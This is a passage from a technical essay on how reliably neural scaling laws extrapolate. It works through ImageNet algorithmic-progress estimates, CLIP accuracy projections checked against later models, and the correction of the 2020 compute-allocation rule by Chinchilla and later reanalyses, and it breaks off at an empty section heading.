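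Sixteen months lies within that interval, and Erdil and Besiroglu call the two estimates consistent, but the difference compounds over time. The formula implies that the methods of 2019, with AlexNet's training images, would reach the predicted 61% with about 2,000 times less compute than AlexNet used. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold saving. For 2022 the formula implies a saving of over 50,000-fold, which leaves about 7 million operations per training image for the whole of training. AlexNet uses more than 200 times as many to process an image once.

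Some of the gap between 44 and 2,000 must come from the measurement. Researchers tune networks for their final accuracy, and EfficientNet-B0 reached AlexNet's level after only four passes, so a run designed for that budget would have done better. Tuning seems unlikely to make up a factor of 46, though. A more likely explanation is that accuracy drops faster at very small budgets than a curve fitted mostly to larger ones predicts.

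Erdil and Besiroglu offer two other explanations for their faster rate. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, and easy targets make progress look slow. But their formula gives a halving time of 7.72 months at 60% accuracy, so the target can't account for the 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, and got 17 months.

The other explanation is better software for running networks on graphics processors. Such software mostly makes the same operations run faster, so it shouldn't change a count of operations. It could affect Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates where they inferred compute from training time, often assuming that processors ran at 30% of their peak speed. If newer software raised that share, newer models used more compute than estimated, and some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from extra compute.

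### Targets close to the data ceiling

Accuracy cannot exceed σ(D), so with AlexNet's 1.28 million images and 2012 methods it cannot pass 85.6%, even with unlimited compute. Reaching 90% requires σ(D) to be 0.9, so D must be ln 9, or 2.197. That takes e^((2.197 − 1.783) / 0.063), or about 700, times AlexNet's data, roughly 900 million images.

The estimate of 700 times the data is very sensitive to the coefficients. With β₁ unchanged and β_data at the ends of its interval, the estimate ranges from about 100 to about 50,000 times. With β₁ at the top of its interval, the ceiling is already 91% and no extra images are needed. These calculations change one coefficient at a time and ignore how the coefficient estimates depend on each other, so they only show how sensitive the answer is.

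The ceiling also seems to explain the oddest result in the paper. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how long it takes for the compute needed for a given accuracy to halve, to show that estimates like Hernandez and Brown's depend on the target accuracy. The last column below shows the halving times calculated from the point estimates, assuming AlexNet's images and 2018 methods.

| Target accuracy | Published halving time (months) | Recalculated for 2018 (months) |
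|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 5.5 |
| 88% | 0.67 | out of reach |

The choice of target hardly matters between 60% and 80%. Almost all of the tenfold difference comes from the 88% target, which was above the ceiling for this number of images until about 2023. Near the ceiling, a tiny improvement in the use of data greatly reduces the compute needed. Between 2021 and 2022, the ceiling rises from 87.6% to 87.8%, and the compute needed for 87% accuracy falls about 20-fold, from 1.7 × 10^25 to 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The improvement in the use of data comes from β_year, the coefficient that is indistinguishable from zero, so a halving time of 0.67 months is very weak evidence of how fast methods were improving.

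Real classifiers didn't follow this part of the curve. By 2021 researchers had reached about 87% without additional training data, and probably no AI model had used 10^25 FLOP by then. The scatter term allows a good classifier to score a percentage point or two above the curve, and near the ceiling that difference corresponds to several orders of magnitude of compute.

### Combinations that nobody trained

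The formula treats compute and data as separate inputs, so it gives an accuracy even for impossible combinations of the two. For a trillion images and 10^12 FLOP in 2022, it predicts 58%. That much compute allows one operation per image, but a color image of the usual size consists of about 150,000 numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu mention this problem and call predictions with far more data than compute meaningless. But their frontiers are curves of compute–data pairs, and someone following a curve towards more data and less compute won't see where the predictions stop making sense.

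Compute, data and date tend to rise together in this sample, so it provides little evidence of how old methods would perform with a lot of compute or new methods with very little. More than half of the classifiers used the same training set, which leaves even less information about the effect of data. Those trained on more images typically started on a different, larger collection and finished on ImageNet, which differs from training on more ImageNet images. The author who replied on LessWrong called the formula "highly uncertain" about data and advised against using it for unusual mixes of data, compute and methods.

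Extrapolation also affects explanations of past progress. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute about 42% of the gain between AlexNet and ViT-e, a large later classifier, to better methods, 44% to compute and 15% to data. They calculate these shares by switching the date, compute and data from the old values to the new ones in every possible order and averaging the gain from each switch. Some orders switch the date first, which requires predicting how newer methods would perform with AlexNet's compute and images. The shares therefore depend on extrapolated steps between the two classifiers, even though both classifiers are real.

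The formula also assumes that methods improve at a constant yearly rate. Erdil and Besiroglu made this assumption because they had few classifiers for the early years, and estimating each year separately would have produced mostly noise. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace really was constant.

A constant rate also implies that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only as long as compute keeps growing, so progress at a fixed budget would eventually stop. This was clearly not the case for image classifiers between 2012 and 2021, when accuracy on roughly AlexNet's budget rose from 63% to 77.5%.

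A milder version may still hold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with an older kind of language model and found a 7.9-fold compute saving at an easy target but a 29-fold saving at a harder one. By contrast, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports no statistically significant change over time in how strongly language models' test scores depend on compute. However, the estimated changes were all positive, and there may have been too little data to detect a real change.

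### Several peaks and a helpful prior

Fitting the formula means searching for the coefficients that make the observed accuracies most likely. Erdil and Besiroglu found that this likelihood often had several peaks, far apart but almost equally high, so quite different accounts of the same progress fitted the data about equally well. The best fit was at a different peak in 2 to 5% of bootstrap samples, depending on the formula.

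That sounds rare, but a 95% interval leaves out only 5% of the samples, so a few strange fits can decide where it ends. Erdil and Besiroglu drew 100 samples for the intervals of the coefficients, which means that each end depends on two or three of them. (They label these intervals 95% in the table and 90% in the text.)

To stabilize the fit, Erdil and Besiroglu added priors, which are assumptions about plausible values that count as evidence alongside the data. Each prior is a normal distribution centered on zero, with variance 1 for α₁, β₁ and the scatter, and 0.09 for the four coefficients that multiply the date, compute and data. These priors penalize large coefficients. They chose the variances by predicting each classifier from the rest. As in Ignatov's comparison of curves, this method rarely tests a formula beyond its data. Without the priors, about 5% of bootstrap samples gave unrealistic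 values for the effect of data. With the priors, they report, the problem of multiple peaks disappeared.

Some such assumption was hard to avoid with so few classifiers and so little variation in data. But the priors suppress the samples that would have widened the intervals, so the published intervals are probably narrower than the data alone would support. Which way the priors move the halving time itself is less clear, because they pull both α_compute and α_year towards zero and the halving time depends on the ratio of the two.

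Even the published interval becomes very wide when extrapolated. Over ten years, a halving time of 25.4 months reduces the compute required 26-fold, one of 8.95 months about 11,000-fold, and one of 3.55 months 15 billion-fold. These figures assume that the formula is right and the rate is constant.

People have nonetheless used the estimate well beyond image classification. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a tool for forecasting advanced AI, takes its baseline rate of efficiency improvement from Erdil and Besiroglu. The rate is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which is equivalent to the nine-month halving time. The later study of efficiency gains in language models also builds on their method. However, the author who answered questions on LessWrong recommended against using point estimates of this kind to forecast when general AI will arrive. The author expected slower gains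 for general AI because ImageNet gives researchers quick feedback and some of the progress on it doesn't carry over to other tasks.

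## Image–text models: a power law fitted to the frontier and projected to larger runs

In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) studied models that learn from images and their captions. They trained every model themselves and kept the recipe nearly fixed, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu fitted their formula to classifiers from many teams. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues fitted a power law to their best runs and extended it to less than six times the compute of the largest of them. Other researchers soon trained larger models of the same kind, so part of the projection can be compared with real results.

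The models follow OpenAI's CLIP design, which uses one network to turn an image into a list of numbers and another to do the same for text. Training moves each image's numbers closer to those for its own caption and further from those for other captions. To label an ImageNet photograph, researchers give the text network a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a kuvasz", and pick the class whose numbers are closest to the image's. The share of photographs labelled correctly is called zero-shot accuracy, because the model has not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples.

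In a name such as L/14, the letter indicates the size of the image network (B, L, H, g and G, from small to large) and the number is the width in pixels of the patches it cuts the image into. "Samples seen" is the number of image–caption pairs, including repeats.

### A straight line through the best runs

Cherti and colleagues used data from LAION, an organization that publishes open collections of captioned images. They trained B/32, B/16 and L/14 on 80 million, 400 million and 2.3 billion pairs, for 3, 13 and 34 billion samples each. They had enough compute for only one run each of the two larger models, H/14 with 34 billion samples and g/14 with 13 billion. The H/14 run used the most compute, roughly 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 290 times as much as the smallest run, and had the highest accuracy, 78.0%.

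They divided the compute axis into bins, kept the best model in each bin (which favours bins with many runs) and fitted a straight line on log-log axes. The 2023 conference version by Cherti and colleagues prints the line as

error = 5.86 · C^(−0.11)

where C is the number of multiply–accumulate operations per sample, in billions, times the number of samples seen. The curve has no floor. Anyone who reuses the formula should know that the exponent has been rounded. The published projections imply a value nearer 0.1114. With 0.11, the formula gives 78.2% for g/14 at 34 billion samples, whereas Cherti and colleagues projected 79.1%.

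| Model | Samples seen | Compute relative to the largest run | Projected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| g/14 | 34 billion | 1.5 | 79.11% |
| G/14 | 34 billion | 2.8 | 80.47% |
| H/14 | 68 billion | 2.0 | 79.73% |
| g/14 | 68 billion | 3.0 | 80.66% |
| G/14 | 68 billion | 5.6 | 81.92% |

These distances are short compared with the factor of 100,000 in Thompson and colleagues' power-law projection for 5% error. Cherti and colleagues wrote that extrapolation has its limits and that they could extrapolate to scales close to those they had measured.

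The projections for 68 billion samples also assume more repetition of LAION-2B than in the observed runs. LAION-2B, the largest LAION dataset they used, has 2.3 billion pairs, so 34 billion samples already means about 15 passes through it, and 68 billion means about 29. Their own runs show that repetition can reduce the gain from longer training. When L/14 went from 13 to 34 billion samples on LAION-2B, its accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points. On the 400-million-pair dataset, where the same change raised the number of passes from about 32 to 85, accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. The fitted line would give a gain of about 2.7 points for that much extra compute. Part of both shortfalls comes from holding the model size fixed, but the difference between them comes from the data.

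### What larger models on the same data reached

The cleanest test is the g/14 model that LAION trained on 34.5 billion samples from the same dataset. Hugging Face's *Model card for CLIP-ViT-g-14-laion2B-s34B-b88K* reports an accuracy of 78.4%, about 0.7 points below the projection. The fitted line predicts that accuracy for a model trained with about a quarter less compute.

The projection missed by 0.7 points, which is large relative to the projected 1.1-point improvement of g/14 over H/14. The actual improvement was about 0.4 points, so a forecast of no improvement would have been closer. I wouldn't read much into one run, though, because two identical runs of B/32 differed by 0.4 points, and changes in batch size (the number of pairs per training step) moved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

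The G/14 result is harder to interpret. Wortsman (2023), in *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*, describes a G/14 model, also called bigG, trained on LAION-2B for 32 billion samples with half of each image's patches left out to save compute. It reached 79.07%. Short further runs on whole images raised this to 79.2–79.45%, and averaging the weights of three of the resulting models gave the usually quoted figure of 80.1%.

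Even the averaged model fell slightly short of the 80.47% projected for 34 billion samples. But that projection assumed whole images throughout. Leaving out half the patches nearly halves the compute per sample, and for that reduced compute the line gives roughly 79.0%, almost exactly what the model had reached before the extra tuning. So G/14 was about a point below the line measured by samples and about on it measured by compute. This is weak evidence for the line, because the recipe had also changed in several other ways, including a batch twice as large.

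Nobody seems to have trained any of the three models on LAION-2B for 68 billion samples, so the largest projections remain untested. For the same recipe, the fitted line was accurate to within about a point a short way beyond the data, with some sign that it was too optimistic.

### Better data at the same compute

Better data changed accuracy much more than the extra compute did. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) set up a competition in which the training code and compute stay fixed and participants change only the dataset. They made their own entry, DataComp-1B, by filtering 12.8 billion pairs down to 1.4 billion. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to filter the same pool and kept about 15% of it. The table shows L/14 models that all trained for about 13 billion samples.

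| Training data | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B | 73.1% |
| OpenAI's private dataset | 75.5% |
| DataComp-1B | 79.2% |
| DFN-2B (Fang and colleagues) | 81.4% |

Trained on DataComp-1B, L/14 beat the g/14 model trained on LAION-2B with nine times as much compute. Trained on DFN-2B, L/14 reached 81.4%, about half a point below the 81.92% projected for G/14 at 68 billion samples, using about a thirtieth of the compute. On the LAION line, reaching that score would take about 25 times as much compute as L/14 used. At larger scale, an H/14 that Fang and colleagues trained on filtered data for 39 billion samples reached 83.4%, or 84.4% with larger images, compared with 78.0% for the H/14 of Cherti and colleagues.

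It is less clear how much of this improvement is general. Gadre and colleagues selected images partly by their similarity to ImageNet. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned their filter on ImageNet's training set and two collections of captioned photographs. In one of their comparisons, fine-tuning the filter raised the ImageNet accuracy of the model trained on the filtered data from 62.4% to 67.8%, but raised its average over 38 tests only from 55.0% to 56.0%. Some of the large shift in the frontier for ImageNet accuracy therefore came from choosing data that suited ImageNet.

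Cherti and colleagues had already suspected that the data affected the slope as well as the level. On ImageNet, OpenAI's CLIP models had an exponent of 0.16, compared with 0.11 for Cherti and colleagues' models, though the OpenAI line was fitted to only three models. On MS COCO, where the task was to find the right image for a caption, OpenAI's models had the lower exponent, 0.05 compared with 0.08. Both groups used nearly the same architectures and training methods, so the data is the most likely cause of the differences. A slope from one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to models trained on another, even when everything else is the same.

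A later model, SigLIP 2, also scored above the largest projection, but its result doesn't test that projection. Its L/16 version reached 82.35% after training on 40 billion samples from Google's private WebLI dataset, using methods that differ from CLIP's. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports better results than the other openly released models in its comparison and fairly points out that the closest competitor had used a filter tuned on the main tests. But SigLIP 2 changes the data, the method and the length of training at once, so its score can't be credited to any one of them.

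### Comparing fitted curves instead of single models

Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* by fitting a curve to each combination of method and dataset. They trained models of 15 sizes on between 1.28 million and 3 billion samples, from datasets of about 1.4 billion pairs, so each run made fewer than three passes over its dataset. They thought heavy repetition had distorted the extrapolations in the earlier study by Cherti and colleagues.

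CLIP and the first version of SigLIP had very similar curves when trained on the same data, which suggests that SigLIP's different loss contributes little to its high published scores. Among datasets, DFN was best for both classification and retrieval. DataComp beat LAION's data on classification and was about equal to it on retrieval.

The main comparison was between CLIP and MaMMUT, a method that also trains the model to write captions. MaMMUT did worse than CLIP with little compute but better with more. The curves crossed between about 3 × 10^19 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP on all three datasets, so a comparison at one small scale would have led to the wrong choice of method for large runs.

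They then projected the accuracy of both methods for an L/14 model trained on 12.8 billion samples from DataComp.

| Method | Projected (95% confidence interval) | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.6% (78.8 to 80.4%) | 79.2% |
| MaMMUT | 82.0% (81.5 to 82.6%) | 80.3% |

MaMMUT outperformed CLIP, as projected, but by about 1.1 points instead of 2.4. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to repeated data, since the curves describe training on mostly new data and these runs made about nine passes. Repetition may be the cause, but CLIP made just as many passes and its result stayed inside its interval. Either repetition hurts MaMMUT more, or its curve was too optimistic for some other reason. The MaMMUT run used less than twice the compute of the largest MaMMUT model in their scaling experiments.

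The fitted floors are also a reason for caution about which method wins at larger scales. With the usual schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate, the floor is an error of 11.1% for CLIP and 7.6% for MaMMUT. With a constant learning rate, which cut the study's compute by 98%, the floor is 12.1% for CLIP and 19.8% for MaMMUT. Nezhurina and colleagues take the constant-rate curves as further support for MaMMUT, which does lead at the scales they trained. But if one extends those curves, CLIP overtakes it again at roughly three times the compute of the 12.8-billion-sample MaMMUT run. Lourie and colleagues had the same difficulty with pre-norm and post-norm.

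### Testing whether a floor helps

The curve that Nezhurina and colleagues used is

error = A · (C + B)^(−α) + E

The constant B makes the curve level off near chance accuracy when compute is very small, and E is the floor it approaches when compute is very large. They adopted this levelling-off at both ends from earlier work, including *Scaling Vision Transformers* by Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), which studied the type of image network that these CLIP models use. Zhai and colleagues found that the frontier roughly followed such a saturating power law, provided model size grew along with compute. They warned that their conclusions might not hold beyond the scale they had studied.

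To check whether the floor, E, was worth including, Nezhurina and colleagues fitted the curve with and without it to models below a compute limit, then predicted the results of larger models they had already trained. These are four of the six predictions, all for models trained on 3 billion samples.

| Model | Measured | Predicted with a floor | Predicted without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 76.6% | 75.3% (74.4 to 76.2%) | 77.8% (77.4 to 78.3%) |
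| CLIP H/14 | 78.4% | 77.3% (76.1 to 78.4%) | 80.6% (80.2 to 81.1%) |
| MaMMUT L/14 | 78.4% | 77.3% (76.5 to 78.1%) | 79.5% (79.2 to 79.8%) |
| MaMMUT H/14 | 79.4% | 79.7% (78.7 to 80.7%) | 82.5% (82.2 to 82.8%) |

Without a floor, every prediction was too high, and the error grew with the distance extrapolated. The intervals were also much narrower, because a curve with fewer parameters can vary less. None of the six intervals contained the measured accuracy, compared with two of six when the curve had a floor, one of them barely. Some misses are expected because these are confidence intervals, not prediction intervals. Giving the curve without a floor more data near the limit lowered its prediction for MaMMUT H/14 only from 82.5% to 82.4%.

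Cherti and colleagues also used a power law without a floor for their 2022 projections. MaMMUT H/14 used 5.7 times as much compute as the limit, almost the same extension as for G/14 at 68 billion samples, and the curve without a floor overshot by 3.1 points. The overshoot may not carry over to the 2022 projections, because Nezhurina and colleagues fitted a much wider range that started with tiny models. But it makes me think 81.92% was probably too high for LAION-2B.

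### Choosing a curve by how well it extrapolates

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, proposed making this kind of test the rule. They argued that a scaling law has to extrapolate accurately, and that a close fit to the observed points is not enough. They compared several existing curves, including the pure power law and the power law with a floor, with a more flexible one:

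(error − E) / (error₀ − error)^p = A · C^(−α)

Here error₀ is the error before any learning, and C is either compute or the amount of training data. When p is zero, the curve is the ordinary power law with a floor. A larger p keeps the error near its starting value for longer before it begins to follow the power law. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues report that this curve extrapolated more accurately than the earlier curves in image classification, translation and language modelling.

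The usual measures of fit can be misleading. In *Inference Compute-Optimal Video Vision Language Models*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four formulas for how a video model's accuracy depends on model size, the amount of video and the amount of training data. When they predicted random fifths of their results from the rest, the weakest formula accounted for 88% of the variation and the best for 98%. When they fitted the formulas to one set of experiments and predicted a separate set, the weakest accounted for only 45% and the best for 92%. Both tests ranked the formulas in almost the same order, but the first made a poor formula look quite usable.

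This kind of test shows only which curve extrapolated best from the smaller models to the larger ones already trained. That curve can still fail if the trend changes beyond those larger models.

### Why the data cannot reveal a later bend

Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, allow for changes in the trend. Their curve joins several power laws smoothly:

error = a + b · C^(−c₀) · (1 + (C/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) · …

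with one bracket for each bend. The constant d₁ says where the bend is, f₁ how gradual it is and c₁ how much the exponent changes. Well before the bend the exponent is c₀, and well after it the exponent is c₀ + c₁. Such a curve can even describe error that rises for a while before it falls again, which a single power law cannot.

Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough bends their curve can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit proves very little. They report that it still extrapolates quite accurately and that a few bends are usually enough. But each bend adds three parameters, and a curve with one bend has six, which is a lot for a frontier made of the best few of 29 runs.

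Adding parameters to the fitted formula can't help with a bend that lies beyond the data. Suppose that error falls with an exponent of 0.11, that the largest trained model has an error of 22%, and that the exponent drops to 0.05 at ten times that model's compute. If the bend is fairly sharp, with f₁ = 0.2, then at the largest model C/d₁ is 0.1 and (C/d₁)^(1/f₁) is 0.1^5, or 0.00001. The bracket multiplies the error by 1.00000012, so up to that point the curve is practically identical to one that never bends. At a hundred times the largest model's compute, the straight line gives an error of about 13% and the bent one about 15%.

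A gradual bend has a slightly larger effect. With f₁ = 1, it raises the largest model's error by about 0.6%, or 0.13 percentage points. This increase is still only a third of the difference between Cherti and colleagues' two identical runs, and a small change in the fitted slope would hide most of it.

Any estimate of where the next bend lies therefore comes from the forecaster's assumptions. These can be reasonable, for example if the curves for other model families bent at a similar point or a known resource is about to run out. For the 68-billion-sample projections, a forecaster could have counted the passes through LAION-2B in advance and expected the gains to shrink, but couldn't have used the fitted line to estimate by how much.

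## How to divide compute between model size and data: the 2020 projection and its correction

A team with a fixed training budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. At six operations per parameter per token, training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

for a model with N parameters that reads D tokens. If the model doubles in size, it can read only half as much. A model that is too large for its budget reads too little, and one that is too small cannot absorb what it reads. The compute-optimal frontier is the lowest loss at each budget when the team gets this balance right.

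A single full-scale training run uses up the budget, so laboratories use small models to find the best balance between model size and data, then extrapolate. From 2020 to 2022, several laboratories relied on a rule that fitted small models almost perfectly but led them to make large models several times too big for the compute they used.

### Two penalties and a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss with a formula that most later work has used:

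L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest achievable loss, set by how unpredictable text is. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. Each of these two terms shrinks as a power law, and neither depends on the other.

To find the best split, replace D with C/(6N) and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. At that point α · A/N^α equals β · B/D^β, so a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much as it lost by reading less. Solving for N gives

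N ∝ C^a, D ∝ C^(1−a), with a = β/(α + β)

If α and β are equal, a is 0.5. Model size and data then both grow with the square root of compute, and the number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget.

### The 2020 rule and its built-in contradiction

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings (the numbers a model looks up for each token), on datasets of up to 23 billion tokens. They found that as compute C increased, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and advised training very large models on a modest amount of text, stopping well before the loss levelled off.

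The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest model used to derive the rule. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on only 0.5 tokens per parameter.

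Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their trends, but they knew the trends had to end, and they worked out where their equations would contradict each other. With the best split of compute, loss fell as C^(−0.050). For a model limited only by its data, loss fell as D^(−0.095). Because data grows so slowly with compute under their rule, this data limit falls only as about C^(−0.03). The curve for the best split starts above the data limit but falls faster, so it eventually crosses the limit. Beyond that point, it predicts a lower loss than the data limit allows.

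The two curves cross at about 10^4 petaflop-days (roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP), with about 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues warned that small changes in the exponents could move this point by a factor of ten either way. They expected the rule to break down there or earlier, and described the point as "still many orders of magnitude away". DeepMind trained Gopher, its 2021 language model, with 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. So Kaplan and colleagues had already estimated, without needing new experiments, that the rule would break down by about the compute budgets at which laboratories later used it.

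### Three estimates close to one half

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent a in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. That gave 0.50. Second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to find the best size. That gave 0.49. Third, they fitted the loss formula to the final losses of all the runs, which gave 0.46.

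The gap between 0.73 and 0.50 looks modest over a tenfold increase in compute, but it compounds.

| Increase in compute | Parameters (a = 0.73) | Tokens (a = 0.73) | Parameters and tokens (a = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times each |
| 10,000 times | about 830 times | 12 times | 100 times each |

Suppose a small model does best with 20 tokens per parameter. With 10,000 times more compute, the 2020 rule would give a larger model 0.3 tokens per parameter, while increasing model size and data in equal proportion would keep the ratio at 20.

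Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result at Gopher's compute budget, almost 200 times the largest of their nine fixed budgets. They estimated that the best model size for this budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, whereas Gopher had 280 billion. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of texts. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The loss formula alone could not have predicted a test score.

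The comparison did not fully isolate the effect of dividing compute differently, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) and stored its parameters at higher precision during training. In a separate comparison at 10^21 FLOP between models with similar shapes and settings, a 2.8-billion-parameter model beat the 4.7-billion-parameter model that the 2020 rule recommended.

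Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these values, the losses of the two large models break down as follows.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

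Gopher has a lower size penalty but a much higher data penalty. By this formula, the best split between model size and data would have reached the same loss with about half of Gopher's compute. Researchers count this saving as algorithmic progress.

The formula also implies that loss changes little near the optimal model size. At Gopher's compute budget, a model with 40 billion parameters would have a loss only 0.004 higher than one with 70 billion. Chinchilla's better performance than Gopher is therefore good evidence that 280 billion parameters was too many, but only weak evidence for choosing between 40 and 70 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two runs at this scale and none at intermediate scales.

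### Errors that faded with scale

The learning-rate schedule turned out to explain little of the difference between the 2020 projection and its correction, though Hoffmann and colleagues reasonably suspected it. The 2020 study had used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for runs of every length. Losses measured partway through came from models whose learning rate was still high, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

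Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed the discrepancy to uncounted embedding parameters. They approximate a model's total size as N + 47,491 · N^(1/3), where N is the number of parameters excluding embeddings. A model with N of 1 million has almost six times that many parameters in total, one with 10 million has twice as many, and one with 1 billion has only 5% more. Leaving out embeddings therefore understates the size of small models much more than that of large ones, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

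To check this, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate losses over the range of model sizes in the 2020 study, and counted parameters as that study did. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published coefficients they used. Their simulation also extrapolates, but downwards, because its smallest model has about a hundredth as many parameters as the smallest one used to fit the formula. But they also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

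Porian and colleagues did more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected one thing at a time on two datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
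| Settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(The starting point is above 0.73 because the 2020 study first measured 0.88 and then adjusted for the effect of batch size.)

Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the experiments behind the 2020 projection, it lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. The best training length for many of the small models was shorter than that, so they were trained on extra text to finish the warm-up. Once models were large enough not to need this extra text, the best amount of data seemed to grow only slowly. The batch size was also too large for small models, which took only a few hundred training steps.

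The two groups attribute different shares of the error to each cause. Porian and colleagues found that counting the output layer, which is as large as the table of token embeddings, lowered the exponent by 0.13 to 0.17. Pearce and Song found that counting embeddings lowered it by 0.25. The groups started from different versions of the 2020 result, so the exact shares probably depend on the set-up. But all these errors are largest for small models and shrink with scale, so they change the slope of a fitted line without making it look curved.

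Nobody could have spotted the problem from how well the line fitted. The uncorrected fits of Porian and colleagues accounted for 99.8% and 99.9% of the variation in the best model size, and the fully corrected ones for 99.8% and 99.7%.

After the corrections, extending the line from about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP to Chinchilla's budget, which is about 23,000 times larger, gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters. That is close for such a long extrapolation, though 70 billion may not have been exactly the best size for that budget.

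Poor settings can also worsen results at the large end of a curve, as Metz showed in *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*. Metz chose a learning rate using simple image networks 64 to 256 units wide, then used it to train eight networks spanning a much broader range of sizes. Their losses lay close to a straight line for more than two orders of magnitude. A network a little over ten times wider than the largest of them did far worse than the line predicted.

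Metz tried 12 learning rates on 12 network sizes, three times each, for 432 runs in total. The best learning rate fell as networks grew, and the wide network came close to the original line when trained with a lower rate. The line had been a decent forecast for a well-tuned network, but not for the network that someone following the recipe would have trained. Metz points out that correcting the learning rate doesn't prevent some other setting from going wrong in the next order of magnitude.

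### A fitting program that stopped early

The 2022 study had a numerical error of its own. Its fit of the loss formula gave an exponent of 0.46, with an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455, which excludes 0.46. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that this fit implied smaller models than their other two methods did. They attributed this to a real bend in the frontier, combined with a fitting method that gave less weight to low-compute runs.

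Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 245 of the data points from the colors in a published figure and repeated the fit without five outliers. They found that the original coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. An interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs.

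The cause was that the original program averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of adding it up. This made the error so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. It also stopped early on the bootstrap samples, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values and the interval came out far too narrow. One of the 2022 study's lead authors confirmed the early stopping. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

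The refit gives an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The exponent's 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as the original interval. At 10^26 FLOP and above, the refit is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, and even that range assumes the formula is right.

The bend may still be real. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their loss frontier and got different slopes. They took this as a sign that the optimal size for large models might be even smaller than they had estimated.

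### Tests of the formula in 2025 and 2026

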